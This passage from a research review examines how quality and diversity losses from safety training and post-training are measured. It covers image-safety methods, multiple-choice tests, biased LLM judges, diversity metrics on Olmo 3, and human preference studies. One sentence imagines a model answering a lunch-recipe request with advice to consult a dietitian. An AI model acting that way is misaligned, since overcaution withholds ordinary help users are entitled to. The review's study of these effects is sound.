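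The paper says that these failures are "largely invisible" to FID and CLIPScore, which is too strong a claim for CLIPScore. All eight methods lowered CLIPScore, and it ranks them in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and SLD. The worst method, SafeCLIP, lost 4.2 points of CLIPScore and 16.2 points of TIFA. DES lost 24% as much as SafeCLIP on CLIPScore and 29% as much on TIFA, so the two metrics give fairly similar estimates of its relative damage. But few readers know whether a one-point drop in CLIPScore is large. FID is more misleading here because it moved in the wrong direction for DES.

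CLIPScore may still fail to show which prompt categories lost quality. Yousaf and colleagues report that it was near 0.30 in every category for DES, including food. But they compare CLIPScore after safety training with the change in TIFA, and we can't tell how much CLIPScore fell without the original model's score in each category.

### When prompt embeddings crowd together

To explain the losses, the researchers examined how safety training had changed the text encoder. They propose that the embeddings of prompts with different meanings become too similar. If "two dogs" and "three dogs" move closer together in their embeddings, the drawing network, which safety training left unchanged, gets a weaker signal about how many dogs to draw.

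They measure the crowding with the embedding spread, after scaling every embedding to length 1:

spread = average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean

spread ratio = spread after safety training ÷ spread before

Suppose the embeddings of two prompts have length 1 and are at right angles. Each is about 0.71 from their midpoint, so the spread (the mean squared distance from the midpoint) is 0.5. If safety training reduces the angle to 60 degrees, each distance falls to 0.5 and the spread falls to 0.25, so the ratio of the new spread to the old is 0.5.

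Their other measure, neighbourhood overlap, shows whether a prompt still has the same nearest neighbours:

overlap = neighbours on both lists ÷ neighbours on either list

If a prompt keeps three of its five nearest neighbours and gains two new ones, the old and new lists together contain seven different prompts, and the overlap is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. DES had an average overlap of 0.52, so a typical prompt kept about two thirds of its neighbours.

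The way these methods protect benign prompts may explain the crowding. They move the embeddings of unsafe prompts toward those of safe ones, while a penalty keeps each benign prompt's embedding close to its original position. The penalty treats each prompt separately, so many small shifts can still change which prompts are close together.

For DES, TIFA fell more in categories with more crowding. Food had the lowest spread ratio, 0.68, and the largest drop. Across the categories, the drop had a correlation of −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbourhood overlap, where −1 would mean the points fell exactly on a downward-sloping line.

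These correlations don't establish that crowding caused the loss. They come from about a dozen categories and one safety method. Some benign prompts have embeddings that partly overlap with the concept of nudity, and safety training might disturb these prompts most, causing the crowding and the errors separately. Crowding also can't explain every loss in the table. The paper classifies MACE as editing the drawing network instead of the text encoder, and MACE still lost 18% on TIFA.

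The repair provides stronger evidence because it changes the suspected cause. SAGE adds two penalties to DES, one for letting the spread fall below its original value and one for changing the similarities among neighbouring prompts. With both penalties, the model scored 75.4 on TIFA, compared with 76.3 for the original model, and only 1.2% of unsafe prompts succeeded. The remaining 0.9-point gap could be due to chance, but the test also can't rule out a real loss of a point or two.

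The spread penalty alone raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5, and the neighbour penalty alone raised it to 76.0. This supports the explanation, but both penalties also keep the encoder closer to its original state overall, which might explain the gain instead. Researchers could check by strengthening DES's ordinary penalty until the encoder changes as little as it does under SAGE, then comparing the TIFA scores. The repair was less complete on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, where TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7.

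### Multiple-choice tests for language models

Papers on language-model safety rely on a different set of convenient scores. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, present ABS-Align, a fine-tuning method that makes a model's refusals depend on more of its network, so that attackers can't disable them by removing a few parts. They ran five common tests to check that the method preserved ordinary performance. ARC-Challenge has science questions, TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions, and MMLU covers academic subjects. WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify what an ambiguous word refers to, and HellaSwag tests whether it can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

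| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.00 | −3.67 | +0.60 | −0.09 |
| WinoGrande | −1.50 | +3.00 | +1.03 | −0.79 |
| MMLU | −1.77 | −0.37 | −3.15 | +0.69 |
| HellaSwag | −2.25 | +2.32 | −2.02 | −1.18 |
| TruthfulQA | +9.14 | +14.26 | +13.78 | +11.75 |

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko reasonably conclude that the method largely preserves general capabilities. All four models improved on average, so their alignment tax is negative by the usual formula, but the improvement comes from TruthfulQA. Without it, three of the four models lost between 0.3 and 1.4 points on average. A gain on TruthfulQA may partly reflect caution, since a model that makes fewer bold statements will repeat fewer misconceptions.

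None of the five tests requires the model to write a paragraph. Usually, a program compares the probabilities the model gives to the options and counts the most probable one as its answer. The score depends only on that choice, so it can't reflect tone, blandness or style. A model can pick the right option for every nutrition question and still respond to a request for a lunch recipe with three sentences about consulting a dietitian.

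A multiple-choice score can even rise while a model loses its ability to write. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found this in small models fine-tuned on narrow tasks, not in safety training. After fine-tuning on ARC, where the training answers are single letters, the most accurate version of Qwen-3-4B scored 86.9% on ARC, up from 78.2%. But models trained this way often answered open questions with a single letter too, so most of their replies to those questions were incoherent.

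### Language models as judges

A developer can avoid the limits of multiple choice by using an LLM judge to grade full answers, but the judge can mislabel them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models 1,840 harmful requests and used Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to detect unsafe content, to label the replies. It labelled many of the incoherent single-letter replies as unsafe, although a single letter contains no dangerous instructions. For the Qwen model, the share of replies labelled harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after training on ARC. A developer who saw only these figures would think the model had become more dangerous, but at least part of the rise occurred because the model had lost the ability to answer.

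The researchers recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity shows how surprising a text is to another language model:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for another language model to predict. If that model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Incoherent replies tend to have high perplexity, so the measure helps catch them. It is much less useful for detecting blandness, because generic phrases are easy to predict. If a model's replies become blander, its perplexity score could improve.

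Judges that compare two answers also have preferences that can hide a decline. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. For each judge, the bias score was:

style bias = share of pairs where it chose markdown − share where it chose plain prose

The scores were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. With no ties, a score of +0.76 means the model chose markdown 88% of the time. Markdown could have made the answers easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The gap is large, though two people judging 30 pairs give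 only a rough estimate of human preference.

The same study tested five AI judges for length bias, using pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. Llama (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. When the shorter answer was incomplete, each judge chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

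A judge with a length bias of +0.40 can make a loss in quality look like a gain. Suppose safety training pads 30% of a chatbot's answers with text that adds nothing, and makes the other 70% slightly worse, so they win only 45% of comparisons with the old version. The judge picks the padded answer in 70% of the padded pairs. The new version's overall win rate is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 45% = 52.5%, so it looks slightly better than the old one.

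These judges are no longer the latest models, and some biases have faded. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested a set of language models that included five from 2026, and found that swapping the order of two answers hardly changed those models' verdicts. But developers could already cancel out a preference for the first answer by running each comparison in both orders. Swapping the order doesn't cancel out preferences about length or formatting, because an answer has the same length and formatting in either position. To correct for those, developers have to choose pairs of similar length and style, or adjust for the difference statistically.

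### When someone names the right feature

A defender of automated metrics could reply that all these failures come from choosing the wrong metric. Once someone specifies the right feature, a program can measure it on thousands of outputs more cheaply and consistently than people can.

The TIFA result largely supports this. TIFA checks individual details, and it clearly showed DES's loss. Nobody had to suspect a problem with food in advance because the benchmark already covered a dozen categories. Lee and Kim show that the features used to calculate FID contain more information than the final score. They compared these features with 24 photographic concepts and traced much of the distance between generated and real images to composition.

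But that human-written list didn't cover everything. One of the three most important combinations of features matched none of the 24 concepts well. To link that combination to food, the researchers needed a second list, made from Inception's own object classes, and even then the match was weak.

Quality losses can also go undetected because nobody runs the right metric. Hu and colleagues published TIFA in 2023, but the DES paper, about two years later, reported FID and CLIPScore. Company test suites have also missed regressions in released products, including some regressions unrelated to safety training.

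Generating automated checks from the prompt works least well for writing. An image prompt usually lists what the picture should contain, and a language model can turn that list into questions about the image, but a request for a funny wedding toast doesn't list what would make the toast funny. A developer can write a check for a known fault, such as counting how many of 1,000 emails open with the same cheerful phrase, but someone has to notice the phrase first.

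Checking many features at once also produces false alarms. Eight safety methods and the 11 categories in the TIFA comparison give 88 comparisons, and at the usual 5% significance threshold, about four would look significant even if nothing had changed. Small categories are especially noisy. RECE appeared to improve the drawing of shapes by 8.7 points, but TIFA has only 69 questions about shape, so the improvement amounts to six answers. A developer who finds a drop in one category can check it by testing both checkpoints on new prompts for that category.

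## How is a loss of diversity measured?

CLIPScore, TIFA and benchmark accuracy all rate one output at a time, so they can't measure diversity, which is a property of a set of outputs. If sixteen people each ask a chatbot for a birthday poem for their grandmother and all get one about her garden, each poem may still deserve a perfect score when rated alone.

To measure diversity, researchers send a model the same prompt many times, score how much the answers differ, and average the result over many prompts. They don't need correct answers to compare with, but they have to decide what counts as a difference, because two answers can use different words for the same idea or nearly the same words for opposite claims.

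### Four ways to score a set of answers

Karouzos and colleagues used four metrics in their study of Olmo 3, and each of them captures a different kind of variety.

Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, or EAD, measures lexical diversity, the variety of words and phrases. An n-gram is a run of n tokens. Long texts repeat more words than short ones, so EAD divides the number of different n-grams by the number that random draws would produce:

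EAD = U ÷ (V × (1 − ((V − 1) ÷ V)^T))

The score divides the number of different n-grams in all the answers together (U) by the number expected from random draws, which depends on the total number of n-grams (T) and the size of the model's vocabulary (V). For example, 200 random draws from a vocabulary of 1,000 words would give about 181 different words, so answers totalling 200 words, 120 of them different, score 120 ÷ 181, or 0.66. The researchers average the scores for n-grams of one to five tokens.

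SBERT diversity measures variety of meaning. Sentence-BERT, a small language model, turns each answer into an embedding, and answers with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions:

SBERT diversity = 1 − average cosine over all pairs of answers

Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. A score near 0 means all the answers have nearly the same embedding, and a score near 1 means they have little in common.

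NLI diversity measures whether the answers make different claims. It uses a natural language inference classifier, a model that estimates how likely one text is to entail or contradict another:

NLI diversity = 1 − average of (probability of entailment − probability of contradiction)

The score is near 0 when the answers imply each other, near 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when they tend to conflict. "The council approved the budget" and "The council rejected the budget" share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings may be close. But if the classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 and entailment 0.02, their NLI diversity is 1.88. The classifier learned from single sentences, so the researchers compare the first sentence of one answer with the first of the other, the second with the second, and so on, which is a crude way to compare two stories.

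The Vendi score estimates how many different answers the set really contains. It starts from a table of the cosines between all the answers, divided by the number of answers. For four answers in which A and B are identical, C and D are identical, and the two pairs have nothing in common, the table is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
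| D | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The next step is to find the table's eigenvalues. If multiplying the table by a list of numbers gives the same list scaled by some factor, that factor is an eigenvalue. Here, (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), so one eigenvalue is 1/2. The list (0, 0, 1, 1) gives another 1/2, while (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) both give 0. The score is:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

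The sum runs over the eigenvalues λ, and eigenvalues of zero add nothing to it. The result is exp(−(½ log ½ + ½ log ½)) = exp(log 2) = 2, so the four answers count as two distinct ones. The score would be 1 if all four answers were identical and 4 if they were all unrelated.

Real answers to the same prompt always have something in common. If the two pairs had a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0, the score would be 1.75, although there would still be two different answers. The Vendi score is therefore more useful for comparing models than for counting different answers. It also uses the same cosines as SBERT diversity, so agreement between the two measures isn't independent confirmation.

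### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Karouzos and colleagues applied these metrics to 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. They used 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, stories and questions on contested topics. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times.

One of the checkpoints was the base model. Three came from the Think line, which is trained to reason before answering, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines go through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The other six checkpoints came from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so the scores apply only to the final answers.

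The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's SBERT diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average SBERT score fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so by this measure, sixteen answers from a final model contained fewer than two distinct ones.

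The two lines lost their diversity at different stages, and the researchers link this to the training data. Think's fine-tuning data came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. However, the two lines differ in more than their data, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint. That checkpoint had 38% of the base model's diversity, and the Instruct fine-tuning raised this to 62%. Instruct's −38 in the table is therefore the net result of a large loss and a partial recovery. The recovery suggests that broader data can restore some diversity.

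The 93% for reinforcement learning alone is less impressive than it looks, because these models had changed much less. On a test of school maths, they answered between 50% and 61% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 93% for the final Think model and 80% for the final Instruct model. Diversity also depended on the type of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while a model rewarded for working code kept 88%.

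The researchers also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to check whether reasoning was making the answers less diverse. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, but in their own figures, the final Think model's SBERT diversity roughly doubled on three summarization tasks without reasoning. On one of them, it rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got much worse, so some of the added variety probably came from mistakes. Diversity barely changed on most of the other tasks, which supports the conclusion that users can't restore variety just by switching reasoning off.

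### More varied words, more similar stories

A developer who measured only the variety of words could have concluded that post-training made Olmo 3's stories more diverse. On a set of creative-writing prompts, the metrics gave these results:

| Model | EAD (words) | SBERT (meaning) | NLI (claims) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.54 | 1.16 | 6.9 |
| Think, final | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 2.6 |
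| Instruct, final | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 2.6 |

Word-level diversity more than tripled, while semantic diversity fell by 63%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the finished models use varied wording to express much the same content. The word-level score, EAD, may also have risen because post-training removed repetition within individual stories. EAD pools the phrases from all the answers, so a base model that repeats a sentence several times within one story gets a low score even if its sixteen stories have nothing in common.

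The NLI scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the stories still differed in what happened, though these scores only compare the stories sentence by sentence. No single metric is enough to determine how similar the stories would seem to a reader.

The finished models' stories were also better, according to an LLM judge. GPT-4.1 mini preferred both the final Think and the final Instruct model to the base model in 97% of comparisons. Models trained only with reinforcement learning won about half the time. The judge compares one story with another, so a model's win rate can be close to 100% even if the model writes nearly the same story every time.

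### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

Some loss of diversity is welcome. If a model answers a maths question sixteen times and gives eight different wrong answers, its diversity score is high, but the variety isn't useful. Training that removes the wrong answers will lower the score.

For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured SBERT diversity twice, once over all the answers and once over only the correct ones. The drop among correct answers is the part that removing mistakes can't explain:

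share due to narrowing = drop among correct answers ÷ drop among all answers

On the school maths test, the diversity score for all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The drop among correct answers is about 70% of the drop for all answers (0.085 ÷ 0.121), and the remaining 30% comes from having fewer wrong answers.

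The share of the loss that was narrowing varies widely by task. For the final Instruct model, the published scores give about 91% on a test of following instructions and 10% on HumanEval, a programming test. On MBPP, another programming test, the paper reports a share of 38%, but the scores in its appendix give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. The paper may have swapped the share that was narrowing with the share that wasn't, since 38 and 62 add up to 100.

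These shares are rough, because the models don't solve the same problems. The base model solved only 14% of the HumanEval problems within 16 attempts, compared with more than 95% for the finished models. Its score for correct answers therefore comes from a small group of problems, probably the easier ones. Comparing the models only on problems they can all solve would be fairer.

Variety among correct answers is useful, for example in majority voting, where a model answers a question several times and the most common answer counts. Two of the Olmo checkpoints had almost the same accuracy on an algebra test, about 49%, but one had twice as much diversity among its correct answers. Voting raised that model's accuracy by 15 points and the other's by 7. The difference in diversity may not be the only cause, since the two models were trained very differently.

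This split doesn't work for stories because they have no answer key. A developer could discard incoherent stories before measuring diversity, but would still have to decide how much variety among the rest is enough.

### Evidence for and against a general collapse

Other studies have found the same narrowing. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports very similar outputs across many model families and sizes. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it favours a few. The average was 1.48 for a base model and 0.96 for its aligned version. The paper concludes that the aligned model can't produce answers with diverse meanings, but that doesn't follow from the entropy alone, because even a few likely options at each token allow a huge number of different texts.

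In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tested whether rewording a request changes the answer. They gave two open models 15 random-choice tasks, such as picking a digit from 0 to 9, and worded each task in 100 ways. The base models' favourite choices depended heavily on the wording. After supervised fine-tuning, all the wordings led to nearly the same pattern of choices, which closely matched one the base model had already produced for some wording. Later training stages mostly concentrated the probability further on the already popular options.

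Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that a model can also be too varied. They compare models with people using the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt match:

collision ratio = model's collision probability ÷ people's collision probability

If people split evenly between yes and no on a survey question, two random answers match half the time, so the collision probability is 0.5. A model that says yes 70% of the time has a collision probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The ratio of the model's collision probability to people's is 1.16, which means the model is too uniform. If people split 70 to 30 and the model splits evenly, the ratio is 0.86 and the model is too varied.

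The researchers tested four models that had already learned to follow instructions. On survey questions, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers varied too little. On programming problems, where the researchers measured structural similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied more than human programmers did. Further fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios toward 1 from both directions.

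Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's diversity can differ from that of the data it imitates:

difference in collision probability ≤ √(KL divergence of the model from the data)

If the KL divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A model that imitates its training data closely enough must therefore be about as varied as that data, and it must become narrow if the data is narrow. This fits the Olmo results, where the steepest loss came from fine-tuning on the output of two teachers. Supervised fine-tuning reduces diversity when the examples are less varied than the base model's own answers, but it need not otherwise.

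Evidence about style is more ambiguous. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) compared how often 24 features of style, such as headings, bullet points and the phrase "delve into", appear in models' outputs and in human text. Some base models overused these features before any instruction training. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, wrote "delve into" at 178 times the human rate. Mahapatra also compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions, found no statistically significant difference, and concluded that alignment doesn't widen the gap between models' style and human style.

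That conclusion is too strong. The average overuse grew in three of the four pairs and fell slightly in the fourth. In one pair it rose from 8 to 105 times the human rate, with headings alone accounting for most of the 105. Because a few extreme features like this dominate the averages, the test had little power to detect a change. The study did not detect a widening, but it does not rule one out. It also measures distance from human style rather than diversity, and a model can put headings in every answer while still giving varied advice.

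### Elara, Elias and the trouble with banning names

Repeated character names are an easily counted sign of sameness. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. In a typical model's stories, more than a fifth of the named characters had the same name, and Elara and Elias were among the most common names in all four languages. This repetition doesn't just reflect how popular the names are in real life, since 16.6% of the characters in the French stories were called Leo, a name given to 0.7% of babies in the French register.

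Their main metric is the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

chance of a match = Σ c × (c − 1) ÷ (N × (N − 1))

N is the number of named characters, c is the number with a particular name, and the sum runs over all the names. If three of ten characters are called Elara and the other seven all have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is 3 × 2 ÷ (10 × 9), or 6.7%. The models averaged 7.3% when they chose names freely.

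Asking the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Banning each model's 20 most common names nearly eliminated matches on those names, but the chance of a match on another name rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Gemma, for example, started using Hemlock instead. The paper describes the new names as just as concentrated, although the overall chance of a match was still far lower than before the ban. The ban also reduced the share of characters in English stories with a real, registered first name from 52% to 20%.

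A developer who counts only uses of the name Elara would conclude that the ban was completely successful. The matching formula doesn't need a list of names, so it also detects repeated uses of Hemlock.

The experiment doesn't show where the habit comes from, because it didn't compare models before and after post-training. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. The likely cause there is a batch of similar stories, not safety training.

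### Does safety data reduce diversity?

The studies above can't answer this question because none of them separates the effect of safety examples from the effect of post-training as a whole. Research that varies the safety data often measures something else. For example, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) mixed safety examples with several general datasets and found that larger safety gains came with larger losses of general capability, but it didn't measure diversity.

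Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, come closer. They took LLaMA-7B, an early open model, after supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, and trained it further with four preference-based methods on about half ordinary and half safety examples. On one set of harmful prompts, the best method cut the share of harmful answers from 58% to 11%.

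The researchers' combined diversity score hardly changed. It was 0.469 before this training and between 0.459 and 0.485 afterwards, depending on the method. But the score includes both EAD and embedding distance, which can move in opposite directions, as they did in the Olmo results. When Janiak and colleagues measured embedding distance alone, with the models set to choose words more randomly, they found that three of the four methods had reduced it slightly.

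The paper says its design isolates the effect of adding safety data, but the training method changed at the same time. Preference optimization itself could cause a small loss of diversity, and a gain from the ordinary examples could hide a loss caused by the safety data. To separate these effects, the researchers would have to train another model with the same method on the ordinary examples alone, then compare sixteen or more answers per prompt from each model. For supervised fine-tuning, an outside team could make that comparison with the two existing versions of Tulu 3.

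## What do human preference studies notice and miss?

Human preference studies can reveal a fault that nobody thought to define because, unlike diversity metrics, they don't require anyone to decide in advance which differences count. TIFA would miss the teacup with two handles, but a person who sees it beside a normal one will probably object. But people can judge only what the study shows them, and many of them like typical answers.

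### How a side-by-side study works

To test a safety fine-tune, a developer collects prompts, ideally a random sample of what users send. The checkpoints from before and after the training answer every prompt under the same settings. Raters see each pair of answers without knowing which checkpoint wrote which, and choose the better one or, if the study allows it, declare a tie. A program randomizes which answer appears on the left, so that a habit of picking the left one doesn't favor either checkpoint.

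The win rate depends on how the developer treats ties. Suppose 100 comparisons give 22 wins to the new checkpoint, 18 to the old one and 60 ties. If the developer discards the ties, the new checkpoint's win rate is 22 ÷ 40, or 55%. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 52%.

### How many comparisons a small loss takes

Suppose safety training spoils one answer in fifty and leaves the rest as good as before. The new checkpoint loses the comparison with the spoiled answer and wins half of the others, so its win rate is 0.98 × 50%, or 49%. The variance of an even choice is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the usual rule (a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power) gives:

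7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 19,600 comparisons

At a minute each, these comparisons would take about 327 hours to read. A tie option can reduce the number of comparisons needed, because raters no longer have to guess between equally good answers. If they call 60% of the evenly matched pairs ties, about 8,100 comparisons are enough. However, judgments from the same rater are not fully independent, which raises the number needed.

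*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses a stricter standard of 90% power, which raises the number of votes needed from 19,600 to 26,300. Lee applied this standard to Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote. Even among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, 17.6% had a win rate within ten points of 50%. In one of Lee's examples, a model wins 56% of a 50-vote pilot, which implies that a full study needs about 731 votes, more than a typical Arena pair receives. But the pilot has a standard error of seven points, so the true win rate could easily be 50%, and the planned study could be far too small.

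Lee concludes that an inconclusive preference study often results from too few judgments and does not show that two models are equally good. This matters even more when evaluating a safety fine-tune, because two checkpoints of one model usually differ less than two separate models do.

Choosing prompts carefully helps substantially only when the quality difference is concentrated in a few kinds of prompt. A developer can then run a small first round to find those kinds and collect the remaining judgments there. When the difference is spread evenly over all kinds, Lee proves that no way of dividing up the judgments does much better than sampling each kind in proportion to its share of the prompts.

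### A model that writes the same story every time

A study that rates single answers cannot detect lost diversity, even with an unlimited budget. Suppose the old checkpoint can write ten different bedtime stories, which raters would score between 5 and 8 out of 10. The new checkpoint writes one story, which would score 9, every time. It wins every comparison, even though a parent who asks for a story on ten nights gets the same one each night.

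The reason is in the formula for the expected win rate:

win rate = Σ q(a) × w(a)

Here q(a) is the probability that the new checkpoint writes answer a, and w(a) is the probability that a beats an answer from the old checkpoint. The win rate is the average of w(a) weighted by q(a), so it can't exceed the largest w(a). If three stories win 60%, 55% and 50% of their comparisons, a model that writes them equally often has a win rate of 55%, while a model that writes only the first has a win rate of 60%. A developer who picks checkpoints by win rate will choose the repetitive model, which is how the final Olmo 3 models could win 97% of story comparisons while their stories grew more alike.

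### Showing raters several answers at once

Raters can see repetition if each side of the comparison contains several answers. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) used a form with two columns of three responses, each column from a single system. Raters first judged the quality of every response, then said which column was more varied overall, in style and in ideas. The instructions told them to pick the other column if one was too poor to judge. This rule keeps gibberish from being rated as more varied, but it also lets quality affect the diversity score.

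In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a prompt that asks a model for several answers and their probabilities. For each type of writing, 30 people compared pairs of outputs from the same method and rated them from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average rating rose from 1.83 with an ordinary prompt to 3.01 with the new one for jokes, and from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories. Raters agreed closely about jokes and stories, but less closely about poems.

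Judging variety is harder than it sounds, even with a whole set in view. A team mostly from Google DeepMind, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, showed people pairs of image sets and asked which was more diverse. The researchers had built the sets to vary in a known way, so each question had a right answer:

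| Instructions to raters | Correct, sets of 4 images | Correct, sets of 8 images |
|---|---|---|
| Judge diversity in general | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Judge a named attribute, such as colour | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| Count the variants of the attribute first | – | 77.9% |

The first row understates how well people judge diversity. In some pairs, one set showed a single kind of object that varied in the chosen attribute, and the other showed several kinds that did not. A rater who had not been told that the question was about colour could reasonably find a mix of red fruits more diverse than apples in several colours. Still, the experiment shows that "which set is more diverse?" is too vague a question. One set of eight chairs counted as fully diverse because the prompts had specified different materials, but every rater saw only three or four kinds of chair, since iron, aluminium and other metals look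 much the same.

People can also disagree about which text is more diverse. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), five people chose the more diverse of two sets of sentences, and their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

When raters agree, researchers can use their judgments to test the automated metrics. Albuquerque and colleagues found that the Vendi score, with the best choice of embeddings, matched human verdicts about 65% of the time, and about 80% when the two models being compared differed more.

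### Why raters favour typical answers

Raters may also prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and explain it with findings from psychology that people like what is familiar and easy to process.

To measure it, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. As a measure of how typical each answer was, they took the average log probability per token that a large base model gave it. They then fitted this formula for the reward, which stands for the helpfulness rating:

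R(y) = true quality of y + α × log p(y)

α measures how much raters reward text for being typical, and it would be zero if they cared only about quality. It was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, so raters rewarded typical text even when they considered both answers equally correct.

The effect on training follows from the formula for the ideal result of reward training, in which the new probability q(y) is proportional to p(y) × exp(R(y) ÷ β). Putting in the biased reward turns the extra term into exp(α log p(y) ÷ β), which equals p(y) to the power α ÷ β. The result is:

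q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

When several answers have the same true quality, the last factor cancels and only the power remains. Any positive α makes the power greater than 1, which increases the share of answers that were already common. If α equals β, the power is 2, so the probabilities are squared. For three equally good answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With a power of 4, the first answer's probability would be about 0.87.

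A developer can't use the measured values of α to predict the power, because they describe the average log probability per token, while the training formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Two equally correct answers can also differ in quality. If the more typical one is clearer or better organised, part of the "bias" is a sensible preference. There is good evidence for the direction of the effect but only weak evidence for its size.

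Collecting more ratings would not remove raters' bias toward conventional answers because, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, even a perfectly estimated reward preserves it. The bias also affects preference studies used to detect quality losses. If raters like conventional answers during training, similar raters will probably like them in later tests, so a model's win rate can rise as its answers become blander.

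### Preference scores up, variety down

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the open image generator FLUX.1 Dev with four reinforcement learning methods. The training was unrelated to safety. Its reward was HPS-v2.1, a model that predicts which images people prefer.

| Model | Preference score | Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Variety of light and colour |
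|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, before training | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align (the paper's own method) | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

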